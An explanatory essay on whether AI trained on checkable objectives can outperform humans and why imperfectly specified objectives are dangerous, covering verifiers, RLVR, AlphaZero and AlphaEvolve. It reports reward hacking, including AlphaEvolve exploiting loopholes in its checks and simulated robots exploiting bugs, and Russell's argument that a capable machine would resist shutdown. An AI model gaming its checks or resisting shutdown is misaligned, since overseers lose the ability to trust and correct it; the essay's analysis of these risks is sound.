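# Can AI Outperform Humans at Any Precisely Specified Objective, and Why Would That Be Dangerous?

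## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

Developers train many artificial intelligence (AI) systems by choosing a score, such as the number of games won or mathematics problems answered correctly, and adjusting the system to raise it. In some fields, the resulting systems perform far better than any person. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, beat the world champion Ke Jie in 2017. A general argument about AI builds on this pattern with two claims. The capability claim is that training can push a system past human performance at any goal people can state precisely enough for a machine to check. The danger claim is that people cannot state everything they want in that form, so a very capable system will pursue something close to what they wanted and damage whatever they left out.

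Two short essays from 2025 state the capability half of the claim in its current form. In July the AI researcher Jason Wei wrote in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized", which he offered as a reading of the history of deep learning. In November Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in *Verifiability* that conventional programs automate tasks a programmer can specify as a fixed procedure, such as typing or bookkeeping, while neural networks automate tasks whose results somebody can verify. The developer supplies a test of success, and training searches for a program that does well on it. Karpathy expects rapid progress on such tasks, "possibly beyond the ability of top experts". His examples are mathematics, code and the amount of time that people spend watching videos.

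The danger half of the claim is much older. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, had a version of both the capability half and the danger half. He described checkers programs that adjusted their strategy based on past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed them. He also warned that when people start a machine too fast and irrevocable for them to interrupt, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His examples include a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles, and a machine that learns strategy from a war game and wins on points while sacrificing national survival. Later retellings tend to omit Wiener's point that the danger comes from speed as well as from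 the wrong purpose, because people who cannot keep up with a machine do not know when to turn it off.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, extended the warning to the whole field. The standard model of AI, as Russell (2022) calls it in *If We Succeed*, is to build machines that optimise a fixed, known objective. He grants that this works on a simulated Go board, but he calls the model a mistake because, outside such artificial settings, he sees "very little chance that we can specify our objectives completely and correctly". In his account, a very competent machine with an imperfectly stated objective is dangerous even if it has no wishes of its own. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, had already likened the result to the story of King Midas.

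### Objectives, rewards and verifiers

An objective, or target, is the quantity or condition that developers train or tell a system to achieve. The purpose is what the developers actually want, whether or not they can write it down. An objective is a proxy when developers use it in place of the purpose because they can measure it. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) illustrates the gap between purpose and objective with a robot that has to carry a mug. The designer wants the mug in its new place, on time, with nothing broken, which the paper calls the ideal specification. The formula the designer writes, called the design specification, may reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalise it for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong spot. The robot's actual behaviour, called the revealed specification, may match neither.

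In reinforcement learning, a system makes an attempt and receives a numerical score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely by changing the policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions or answers. The verifier is whatever scores the attempt, which may be a program, a test, another model or a person. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, defines a verifier as a mapping from a context and a candidate behaviour to a score.

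For language models, the systems behind chatbots, the variant that matters most here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and returns the reward. Karpathy, in a year-end review that the blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes, described it as the major new stage of training that year. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual domains (mathematics, code with unit tests, formal logic, factual questions with a database behind them, games) and gives a formula. Training looks for the policy π that makes

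E[verify(y, y*)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

as large as possible. Here y is the model's answer, y* the reference answer and E the average over questions and answers. The term D measures how far the policy has drifted from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets how heavily drift counts against it. Nothing in the formula refers to what the developers wanted. Their purpose enters only through the function "verify".

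*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a small experiment with this procedure. A language model was trained on tasks in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check code against a formal statement of what the code should do. Its average reward on the validation problems rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581 after 430 steps. By the final checkpoint it had slipped to 0.539, while the reward on training problems had reached 0.752, which suggests that some of the gain was specific to the training problems. A rising reward also doesn't establish what the model has learned, so the study examined whether the gains came from properly verified programs or from degenerate strategies that exploited a reward given in stages.

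Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means scoring well on an objective in a way that fails the objective's purpose. It is a special case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking its purpose once people make it the target. The size of the gap between score and purpose may depend on optimisation pressure, which is how hard a training or search process selects for a high score. One rough gauge of that pressure is the number of attempts the process compares.

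### Six premises

None of these writers sets the argument out step by step. Reconstructed from what they wrote, it needs six premises.

1. Training can raise a system's score on a checkable objective, that is, one on which an automatic procedure can score an attempt quickly, cheaply and reliably.
2. Such training does not stop at the human level.
3. The advantage carries over from the training environment to the real world.
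4. People cannot write their purpose fully into the objective.
5. Strong optimisation of an incomplete objective damages what the objective omits.
6. When the system has enough reach, the damage is catastrophic and nobody can undo it.

The capability half of the claim needs premises 1 and 2, and also premise 3 if it is to apply beyond games, puzzles and benchmarks. The danger half needs premises 4 to 6 as well as the first three, because without a powerful optimiser an incomplete objective is only a familiar nuisance, as in offices that set quotas. Someone who accepts premises 1 to 3 but rejects premise 4 should expect very capable machines that do what people want.

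The sources support some of the six premises more than others. Wei and Karpathy argue that AI can be trained on tasks that can be scored, and that this training can take it past human experts. But Karpathy expects progress to lag on tasks that mix real-world knowledge, context and common sense, which counts against a simple reading of premise 3. Russell argues mainly for the last three premises. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he added a step that links the damage in premise 5 to the permanence in premise 6. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine with almost any objective will resist being switched off, because it would fail at the objective if it were off. Staying in operation is therefore an instrumental goal, something that helps with almost any final goal, as money and computing power do. The AI safety researcher Paul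 Christiano has sketched how control could also be lost gradually, as society increasingly bases its decisions on what it can measure.

Rudner and Toner, writing in 2021, qualify premise 6. They expect people to notice most specification failures quickly and the damage to stay small, but only while machine learning does narrow, well-defined jobs such as detecting credit card fraud. They also point out that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm, for instance if its designer is malicious. Rejecting the argument's conclusion would therefore rule out one route to disaster but would not show that capable AI is safe.

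### Three meanings of "precisely specified"

The phrase "precisely specified objective" can mean three different things, and the argument depends on keeping them apart.

An objective is exact on paper when a rule settles how well every possible outcome meets it, even if nobody can apply that rule. An objective is checkable when an automatic procedure can apply the rule quickly, reliably and with few resources. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, makes this distinction formally. It defines a set of valid pairs of problem and solution without assuming that any available algorithm can decide which pairs are in the set. It then adds, only for what it calls verifiable domains, a procedure that always finishes and returns 1 exactly when the solution is valid. An objective is faithful when scoring well on it always serves the purpose behind it. Faithfulness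 depends on what somebody wants as well as on the objective, so inspecting the objective alone cannot establish it.

Five cases show how the meanings separate.

| Objective | Exact on paper? | Checkable? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at chess | Yes | Yes | Yes, if winning is the purpose |
| Fewest deaths in the year 2100 | Yes | Not now | No |
| This quarter's profit | Yes, given accounting rules | Yes, at the quarter's end | No |
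| Pass a test suite | Yes | Yes | Only as far as the tests go |
| Be kind | No | No | No: there is no score to be faithful |

Chess has all three properties, which is one reason it is both a persuasive example and an unrepresentative one. Even for chess, the entry in the last column is conditional, because a parent who plays to interest a child in the game would defeat that purpose by winning every time.

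Minimizing the number of deaths in 2100 is a precisely specified objective, but no verifier can score a plan for it before the year is over. The objective is also unfaithful to what people want, because it would be fully met if the last person died in 2099. It allows this because it is consequentialist, meaning that it scores only the outcome and not the actions that led to it.

A firm's accounts give a figure for quarterly profit, though three months is a long wait for feedback in machine training. The figure rises if the firm cancels maintenance or misleads its customers, but the owners presumably also want the firm to exist next year. Satisfaction scores at a call centre, an example in the World Economic Forum's *Before superintelligent AI can solve major problems* (2026), are the same type of target, as is Karpathy's example of time spent watching videos. Rudner and Toner describe keeping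 people engaged on social media as a misspecified objective, because disinformation and extremist material can be highly engaging for some users. The same quantity can therefore be an example of something machines will excel at maximising and of something they should not be asked to maximise.

Test suites, the automatic checks that programmers run on code, fall in between. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes passing the public tests as a necessary but not sufficient condition for correct code. A failed test is good evidence that the code is wrong, but a pass shows only that the tests found none of the faults they check for.

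Kindness does not meet the first requirement, because people disagree about which of two replies to a grieving friend is kinder. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate on tasks where such disagreement remains, since a fixed program returns one verdict for each reply and that verdict contradicts somebody's. A developer can still train on the average of many people's ratings, but that average is a proxy for kindness.

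The argument fails if "precise" changes meaning partway through. Suppose someone reasons that AI can beat people at any precisely specified objective, that "the fewest deaths in 2100" is precisely specified, and that AI can therefore beat people at preventing deaths in 2100. The first premise is plausible only if "precisely specified" means checkable, because training depends on scores, while the second is true only if it means exact. Because the premises use the phrase in different senses, the conclusion does not follow from them.

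Developers can usually state a goal precisely enough for a program to check, but the goal may still not faithfully capture what they want. A reassuring argument makes a similar mistake by confusing these two meanings of "precisely". It is that a machine will do what developers want if they state the goal precisely, which holds when "precisely" means faithfully. An alarmist argument is that every precisely specified objective is dangerous because nobody can specify human wishes precisely, but winning at chess is a precisely specified objective that isn't dangerous.

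Karpathy and Russell use "specify" differently. Karpathy means specifying the method, the steps by which a program does the job, while Russell means specifying the goal. A task can resist specification in Karpathy's sense and still have a checkable result. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls this the specification-verification asymmetry, and argues that people can safely use AI to fold proteins or find proofs because they can verify the answer without reconstructing how the machine reached it. As a cautionary case, it cites thalidomide, which chemists could synthesise before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a model of how much human effort AI-assisted work requires, adds that perfect checking does not reduce the effort of specifying, since someone who can tell whether an output is correct may still not know what the correct output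 is. None of this corrects an unfaithful objective. However, evidence that people cannot write down some methods is not evidence that they cannot write down their goals.

### What makes an objective checkable

Wei's essay begins from the fact that some tasks are far easier to verify than to solve. A Sudoku puzzle takes many trials to fill in and a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to verify as to do. A novel diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") takes seconds to propose and years to test. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a related pattern when language models did the checking. Relative to how well they solved the problems, models verified Sudoku and some other tasks more accurately than tasks such as matrix products, where checking offers no shortcut. A hard problem becomes easy to check once somebody has written an answer key or a good set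 of tests. Some problems can be checked without a key. The Sudoku verifier in *RLVE* (2025), a collection of automatically generated training problems, only tests whether the grid obeys the rules.

Wei derives "verifier's law" from the asymmetry. He claims that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional" to how easy the task is to verify, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He names five properties that make a task easy to verify.

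1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check ranks solutions and does not merely pass or fail them.

One of his examples, finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons, has all five. A program can immediately test any proposed packing and compare its size with the best so far.

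Wei's law is best read as a well-motivated conjecture about where progress comes fastest. He gives no scale for verifiability, so "proportional" is a figure of speech. The condition "possible to solve" means that no failure can refute the law, since a task that AI fails to learn might have been impossible. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties is unlikely to become popular, which leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. Commercial demand further complicates the evidence. In a comment from April 2026 that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy gives two reasons for the dramatic progress in coding. Unit tests supply a clear reward, and business customers pay more for such abilities, so the largest part of the developers' teams works on them.

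Karpathy's conditions concern the environment where a system practises. It has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can begin, efficient, so that many attempts are feasible, and rewardable, so that each attempt can be scored automatically. Wei's list overlaps with the last two but omits resetting, the condition that the real world meets least often. A chess program can start a new game after each loss, but nobody can rerun an election or a pandemic to see whether another policy would have done better.

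### From proof checkers to learned judges

Verifiers also differ in how much a high score proves. Ranked roughly from most to least, they are proof checkers, game scores, simulators, test suites, real-world measurements and learned reward models.

A proof checker is a program, such as Lean, that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. Barring a bug in the checker, no amount of optimisation pressure will make it accept a false theorem, although the theorem proved may not be the one somebody needed. A game score is nearly as reliable. The rules define winning, but a win shows only that one opponent lost one game. Simulators also compute scores exactly, but the results apply to the real world only as far as the simulated one resembles it. Rudner and Toner mention simulated robots that learned to move in physically impossible ways by exploiting bugs.

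Test suites cover the inputs that their writers thought of. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for writing verifiers automatically, reports that on the benchmark Terminal-Bench the official verifiers erred more often by accepting wrong solutions, while the automatically written ones erred mainly by rejecting correct ones. Accepting wrong solutions is the greater hazard in training, because the procedure then reinforces the fault. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says the key advantage of RLVR is that a deterministic verifier has no reward model error, though it acknowledges that a solution may pass without being correct. That assessment is too favorable, since *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audited widely used checkers for mathematical answers and found that their reliability varied by 41 points, mostly because of how they handled blank spaces in the text.

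Real-world measurements rank lower because they are slow and noisy, and because the measured number is usually a proxy for something else. Their place in the order is debatable, because a crash test is more informative about a car than a simulation is. Wan and colleagues explain why robotics lacks the quick, easy checks available in mathematics and code. Success has to be inferred from imperfect sensors, trials take physical time, and one wrong movement can damage the hardware before the trial produces a result.

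The lowest-ranked check is the learned reward model, a neural network that estimates how good an attempt is, often after training on human judgements. Developers use it when no exact check exists. In practice, according to *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the judge is often a language model that developers prompt for a yes or a no, and a single verdict on a complex request can be noisy or underspecified. Splitting the request into a checklist helps, but it also rewards incomplete work, since a reply that meets two of three requirements earns two thirds of the reward. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, ranks learned verifiers below executable and physical checks because their soundness is "empirical rather than guaranteed".

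People can judge almost anything, including kindness, but they are too slow and expensive to score millions of attempts, so their verdicts mostly serve to train cheaper verifiers. Wan and colleagues found that, across the robot verifiers they surveyed, credibility (how strongly a high score indicates success at the task) falls as availability (how cheap, early and frequent the verdicts are) rises. Formal mathematics largely escapes this trade-off because a proof checker is both cheap and credible. Where the trade-off holds, premise 1 conflicts with faithfulness, because the verifiers that can supply enough scores for heavy training are the ones whose high scores are the weakest evidence that the job was done.

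## How training on a checkable objective passes human performance

Premise 2, that training on a checkable objective does not stop at the human level, depends on the standard used to judge a system's attempts. A system can learn to match examples from people, or to raise a score that depends only on the results of its own attempts. Human ability limits the first kind of learning far more than the second.

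### Copying examples and scoring outcomes

Training by imitation, a form of supervised learning, makes a system more likely to choose what the expert chose. A perfect imitator makes each choice as often as the experts did, including their mistakes. If the system finds a better move than the expert's, training makes that move less likely because it differs from the expert's. Under an outcome score, the same move counts as a success if it leads to a win. The score also contains no information about how well people play, so the training procedure doesn't change when the system reaches their level.

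The limit on imitation is loose, because a system that copies many people can average out their mistakes. Suppose three players each pick the better of two moves 60% of the time and err independently. A system that always plays the majority's choice is right 64.8% of the time. Adding more such players raises that figure, but averaging can't correct a mistake that most of them share or produce a move none of them considered.

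In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, compared the two kinds of learning directly. Their paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without any human games. They also trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in a database of expert games. The second network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. The researchers had suggested that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn from it, and this comparison is good evidence for that in Go.

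### Self-play with search

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and produces two outputs. One, p, is a probability for each possible move. The other, v, estimates how likely the player whose turn it is will win. The network starts with random settings, so both outputs are useless at first. Training then repeats a cycle.

1. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 possible continuations, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. At every branch it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found so far beyond that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's own probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. The bonus steers the search towards moves that look promising but that it has hardly explored.
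2. The number of visits to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, and the program draws its move from them. Because the search has looked ahead, π usually favours much stronger moves than p does.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the following quantity smaller:

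(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the estimate v towards the actual result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search. The third keeps the parameters small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

The second term still trains the network by imitation, but the network copies the results of its own look-ahead search. Whenever the network improves, the search improves too, and so does the example it copies. The first term ties this process to who actually won under the rules of Go. Self-play also gives the network an equally strong opponent at every stage, so it always has games it might lose.

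After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences and later favored variations that professionals had not known, but it learned "ladders", among the first things a human beginner learns, only late in training.

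Much of this strength comes from searching during play. The full program reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without search, the network played the move it assigned the highest probability and reached 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion. Training made the search selective enough to be useful, and the search found better moves for the network to learn from.

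Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed the features specific to Go and applied the same method to three games, calling the result AlphaZero. It played two champion programs, Stockfish at chess and Elmo at shogi (Japanese chess), and a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
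|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo in less than two. These times are short because the team generated the practice games on 5,000 specialised chips at once, and a single chip would need more than two years to do four hours of that work. During games, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so it won because it was better at choosing which positions to examine.

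No person played in these matches, so the claim that AlphaZero is superhuman relies on a chain of comparisons. In chess, the chain starts with Deep Blue's defeat of the world champion in 1997 and continues through two decades of stronger programs. The word "general" in the paper's title applies to the training method, which carried over from game to game. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

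### Raising the probability of answers that pass a check

A language model working on a mathematics problem has no opponent, so RLVR needs another standard for judging an attempt. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the model's answers to a question with each other. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same question and the verifier gives each a reward R of 1 (correct) or 0 (wrong). *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for each answer's advantage, the number that decides how training treats it:

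advantage = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Training then changes the model's parameters to make the two correct answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to their advantages. A cap on how far any probability can move and the penalty for drifting from the reference model keep a single update from changing the model too much.

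A rare success counts for more than a common one. If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If seven are correct, each correct answer gets only +0.38 and the one wrong answer gets −2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never answers correctly. When all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

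Earlier algorithms trained a second network to predict how well the model would do on each question. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) explains that GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of the model's answers to the same question. A correct answer therefore scores far above the average on a hard question, where most of the answers are wrong, and only slightly above it on an easy one.

The advantage applies to the whole answer, so when a solution reaches the right result despite a wrong step, the update reinforces that step along with the sound ones. Over many samples, sound steps should appear in correct answers more often than faulty ones, so a signal that only marks answers right or wrong can gradually improve a long chain of reasoning.

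Unlike imitation learning, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not require people to show the model how to solve problems. A method that no mathematician has used earns full reward if it leads to the right answer. This is the main reason to expect RLVR to surpass humans as self-play did, though the analogy is incomplete. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, whereas a fixed set of questions eventually becomes too easy and developers have to find harder ones. RLVR also starts from a model trained on a great deal of human writing, and it can reinforce only answers that the model sometimes produces. Researchers disagree about how much this limits RLVR.

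### Generating, testing and selecting

A third method can surpass human results without changing the model. A program generates many candidate solutions, scores them automatically, keeps the best and generates variations on those. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that does this with computer code. The user writes a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluation function that gives each candidate one or more scores. The system picks a promising program from its database and shows it to a language model, along with other past attempts and their scores. The model proposes an edit, the evaluation function runs the edited program, and the result goes into the database. Evaluating one candidate can take from a few seconds to about 100 hours of computing.

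A simplified case shows the value of making many attempts. Suppose the scores of separate attempts follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the system keeps only the best attempt.

| Attempts | Average best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

If a human expert's work lies four standard deviations above the system's average attempt, about one attempt in 32,000 will match or beat it. A batch of 1,000 has roughly a 3% chance of containing one, while a batch of a million should contain about 30. A mediocre generator can therefore beat an expert if checking that many attempts is practical and the score is accurate. But returns diminish quickly. Going from 1,000 attempts to a million raises the expected best score by only 1.6 standard deviations.

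A system can improve much more if it starts each round of attempts from the best result of the previous round. Suppose it splits its 1,000 attempts into ten rounds of 100, with each round centred on the best attempt so far and the spread staying the same. Each round then adds about 2.5 standard deviations, for a total of about 25, compared with 3.2 from a single round of 1,000. Gains on real problems are smaller because improvements become harder to find near the optimum, but the calculation explains why repeated selection is so much stronger than a single large draw. Self-play and RLVR benefit in the same way, because each update moves the average attempt towards what used to be an unusually good one.

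Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which needs 49, had held the record for that case for 56 years. Within Google, AlphaEvolve improved the scheduling of data centres and sped up the training of the language model it runs on. The approach does not depend on Google's closed models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same type and reports that it matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

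In a larger trial, a team that included the mathematician Terence Tao ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and published the failures as well as the successes (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*). AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution to most of the problems, improved on several and fell short on others. It usually wrote programs to search for solutions instead of writing the solutions directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, so one slow request to the language model could produce a program that tested millions of candidates. Scores that varied continuously sometimes worked better than simple counts, as Wei's fifth property would suggest. For a problem about touching cylinders, a score based on the distances between the cylinders guided the search better than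 a count of how many touched.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding results that were within reach of existing mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find. They don't consider it the right tool where progress needs a deep new idea. Expert users always got better results from it than others. In one experiment, it reached the best known size for a geometric construction only after they told it that size was possible. They also found that it exploited loopholes in their checks.

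It is less clear how much human work the automatic part requires. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem usually took up to a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, describes specialists who needed many months to find the constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions. Both accounts may be right, since a mathematician with a well-defined inequality starts with most of the objective already written. Either way, people had to work out what to score before the system could surpass them.

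### Higher peaks, speed, cost and reliability

"Outpacing" people can mean reaching a better result than any person has, or reaching the same result sooner, at lower cost, or with fewer failures. The argument about danger draws on all four, but a single finding rarely demonstrates more than one or two.

The Go and chess matches show that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero reached a higher peak and were more reliable, but not that they cost less, at least to train. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication algorithm is a higher peak by one multiplication, the smallest possible margin. On some of its other problems, the advantage was mainly cost. For one inequality, Georgiev and colleagues found that the cheapest way to beat the best published bound was to run a small language model many times, with the model costing a few dollars in total. Running more computation in parallel produced good constructions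 faster but cost more.

Anthropic tests each of its new Claude models by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The company's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

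Anthropic calls this performance superhuman, and the model did achieve far more than a person does in a working day. But Anthropic doesn't report how long the model took, so the figures don't show that it worked faster than a person. They also don't include anyone who worked on the task for a month, so the best a person could do is unknown. Anthropic warns against relying on the multiple, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and against reading it as a speed-up of real training. All the figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own products.

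A second comparison in the same report tested people and AI on the research problem of whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents reached a higher score, but they used far more hours than two people work in a week and were not obviously cheaper. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

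The advantage is less certain where no automatic score exists. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asked its models what to do next. A Claude model that could see how each session had ended judged the suggestions, and rated Mythos Preview's better than the human's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the human's choice had been strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

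Contests give a cleaner comparison because people and machines work on the same problems. OpenAI reported that its models solved all 12 problems from the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a competition for university teams, within the five-hour limit. The best human team solved 11 in the same time. Automatic tests can judge solutions to these problems.

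FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% fourteen months later, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), from the technology outlet QbitAI. Between the two scores, Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. Faulty problems may have lowered the earlier score but could hardly explain most of the rise. The benchmark checks answers against a key and does not compare them with those of people who took the same test. Since each problem's author presumably knew how to solve it, a high score is better evidence of breadth and reliability across specialities than of ability beyond that of the best specialist.

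Recent results in mathematics go beyond any existing answer key. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He produced it with Claude, according to *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*, an article in the Uruguayan newspaper El País that draws on reports from Nature and the Associated Press. The version written for the Lean proof checker runs to more than 17 million lines. A week later, Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his own checks, which found that several independent programs had accepted the proof and that the statement it proved matched the intended one. The proof is a clear example of a result beyond what mathematicians had previously achieved, although a mathematician and a model reached it together and the article does not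 separate their contributions. At the end of November, other mathematicians were still reconstructing the argument in ordinary mathematical language.

In the same month, Google DeepMind used Lean to direct a search for algorithms that would need fewer resources on future quantum computers. Nobody can run these algorithms yet. Teams of agents built on the company's Gemini 4 model carried out the search. According to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026), an idea had to pass the proof checker before it could enter a shared notebook, and agents from each team met every four hours to compare proposals. Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026) reports that the new algorithms reduced resource use by a factor of 2.49 to 290 relative to the reference algorithms, depending on the task. For most tasks, resource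 use meant the number of error-protected quantum bits multiplied by the number of times a particularly demanding operation was used. These are improvements in a calculated score, and the figures are the company's own. Infobae notes that DeepMind's announcement mentions no independent evaluation, and that the researchers credit their own knowledge of quantum algorithms for part of the success.

Work on magnetic fields in fusion reactors provides evidence of speed alone. TechRadar's *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors* reports that agents using Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, produced promising candidates within hours. The work extended solutions that Matt Landreman of the University of Maryland had already published with help from GPT-6 Astra Pro. Landreman's solutions contradicted a 59-year-old conjecture, though the article's headline credits Gemini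 4 Argon with overturning it. The researchers still had to check the new derivations, so the reported time covers only the search.

People are still more reliable than AI at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real commissions for which a client had already accepted a freelancer's work. El País reports that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 met the required standard on 41.25% of the projects, up from 21.25% for Claude Opus 5.5. The human success rate is 100% by construction, because the test includes only accepted work, so the comparison somewhat overstates human reliability. Even so, a model from the family that contributed to the Riemann proof failed on more than half of the jobs.

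### Whether one reward could be enough

All these systems pursue narrow scores, or many separate ones. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and his colleagues Singh, Precup and Sutton propose that the abilities people group under "intelligence" can all arise from maximising a single reward in a sufficiently rich environment. For example, a squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rival squirrels. On this view, perception, memory and social skill develop because they help to obtain the reward, without needing objectives of their own. On a small scale, AlphaZero had already learned openings and endgames because they helped it win, though nobody rewarded it for knowing them.

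Silver and Sutton extended the idea in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI systems are running out of things to learn from human data and should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. The systems would learn over long periods, with rewards measured in the world, such as a person's heart rate or exam results. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by practising against a proof checker.

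If the claim in *Reward is enough* were true, premises 1 and 2 would cover far more than a list of checkable tasks, because one well-chosen objective would be enough to produce skill at almost everything. But *Reward is enough* is about what reward could produce in principle, and it offers no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. A squirrel is born with the results of a very long evolutionary search, and today's language models learn from human writing before they are trained with RLVR. Their success with RLVR therefore does not show that reward would have been enough without that writing.

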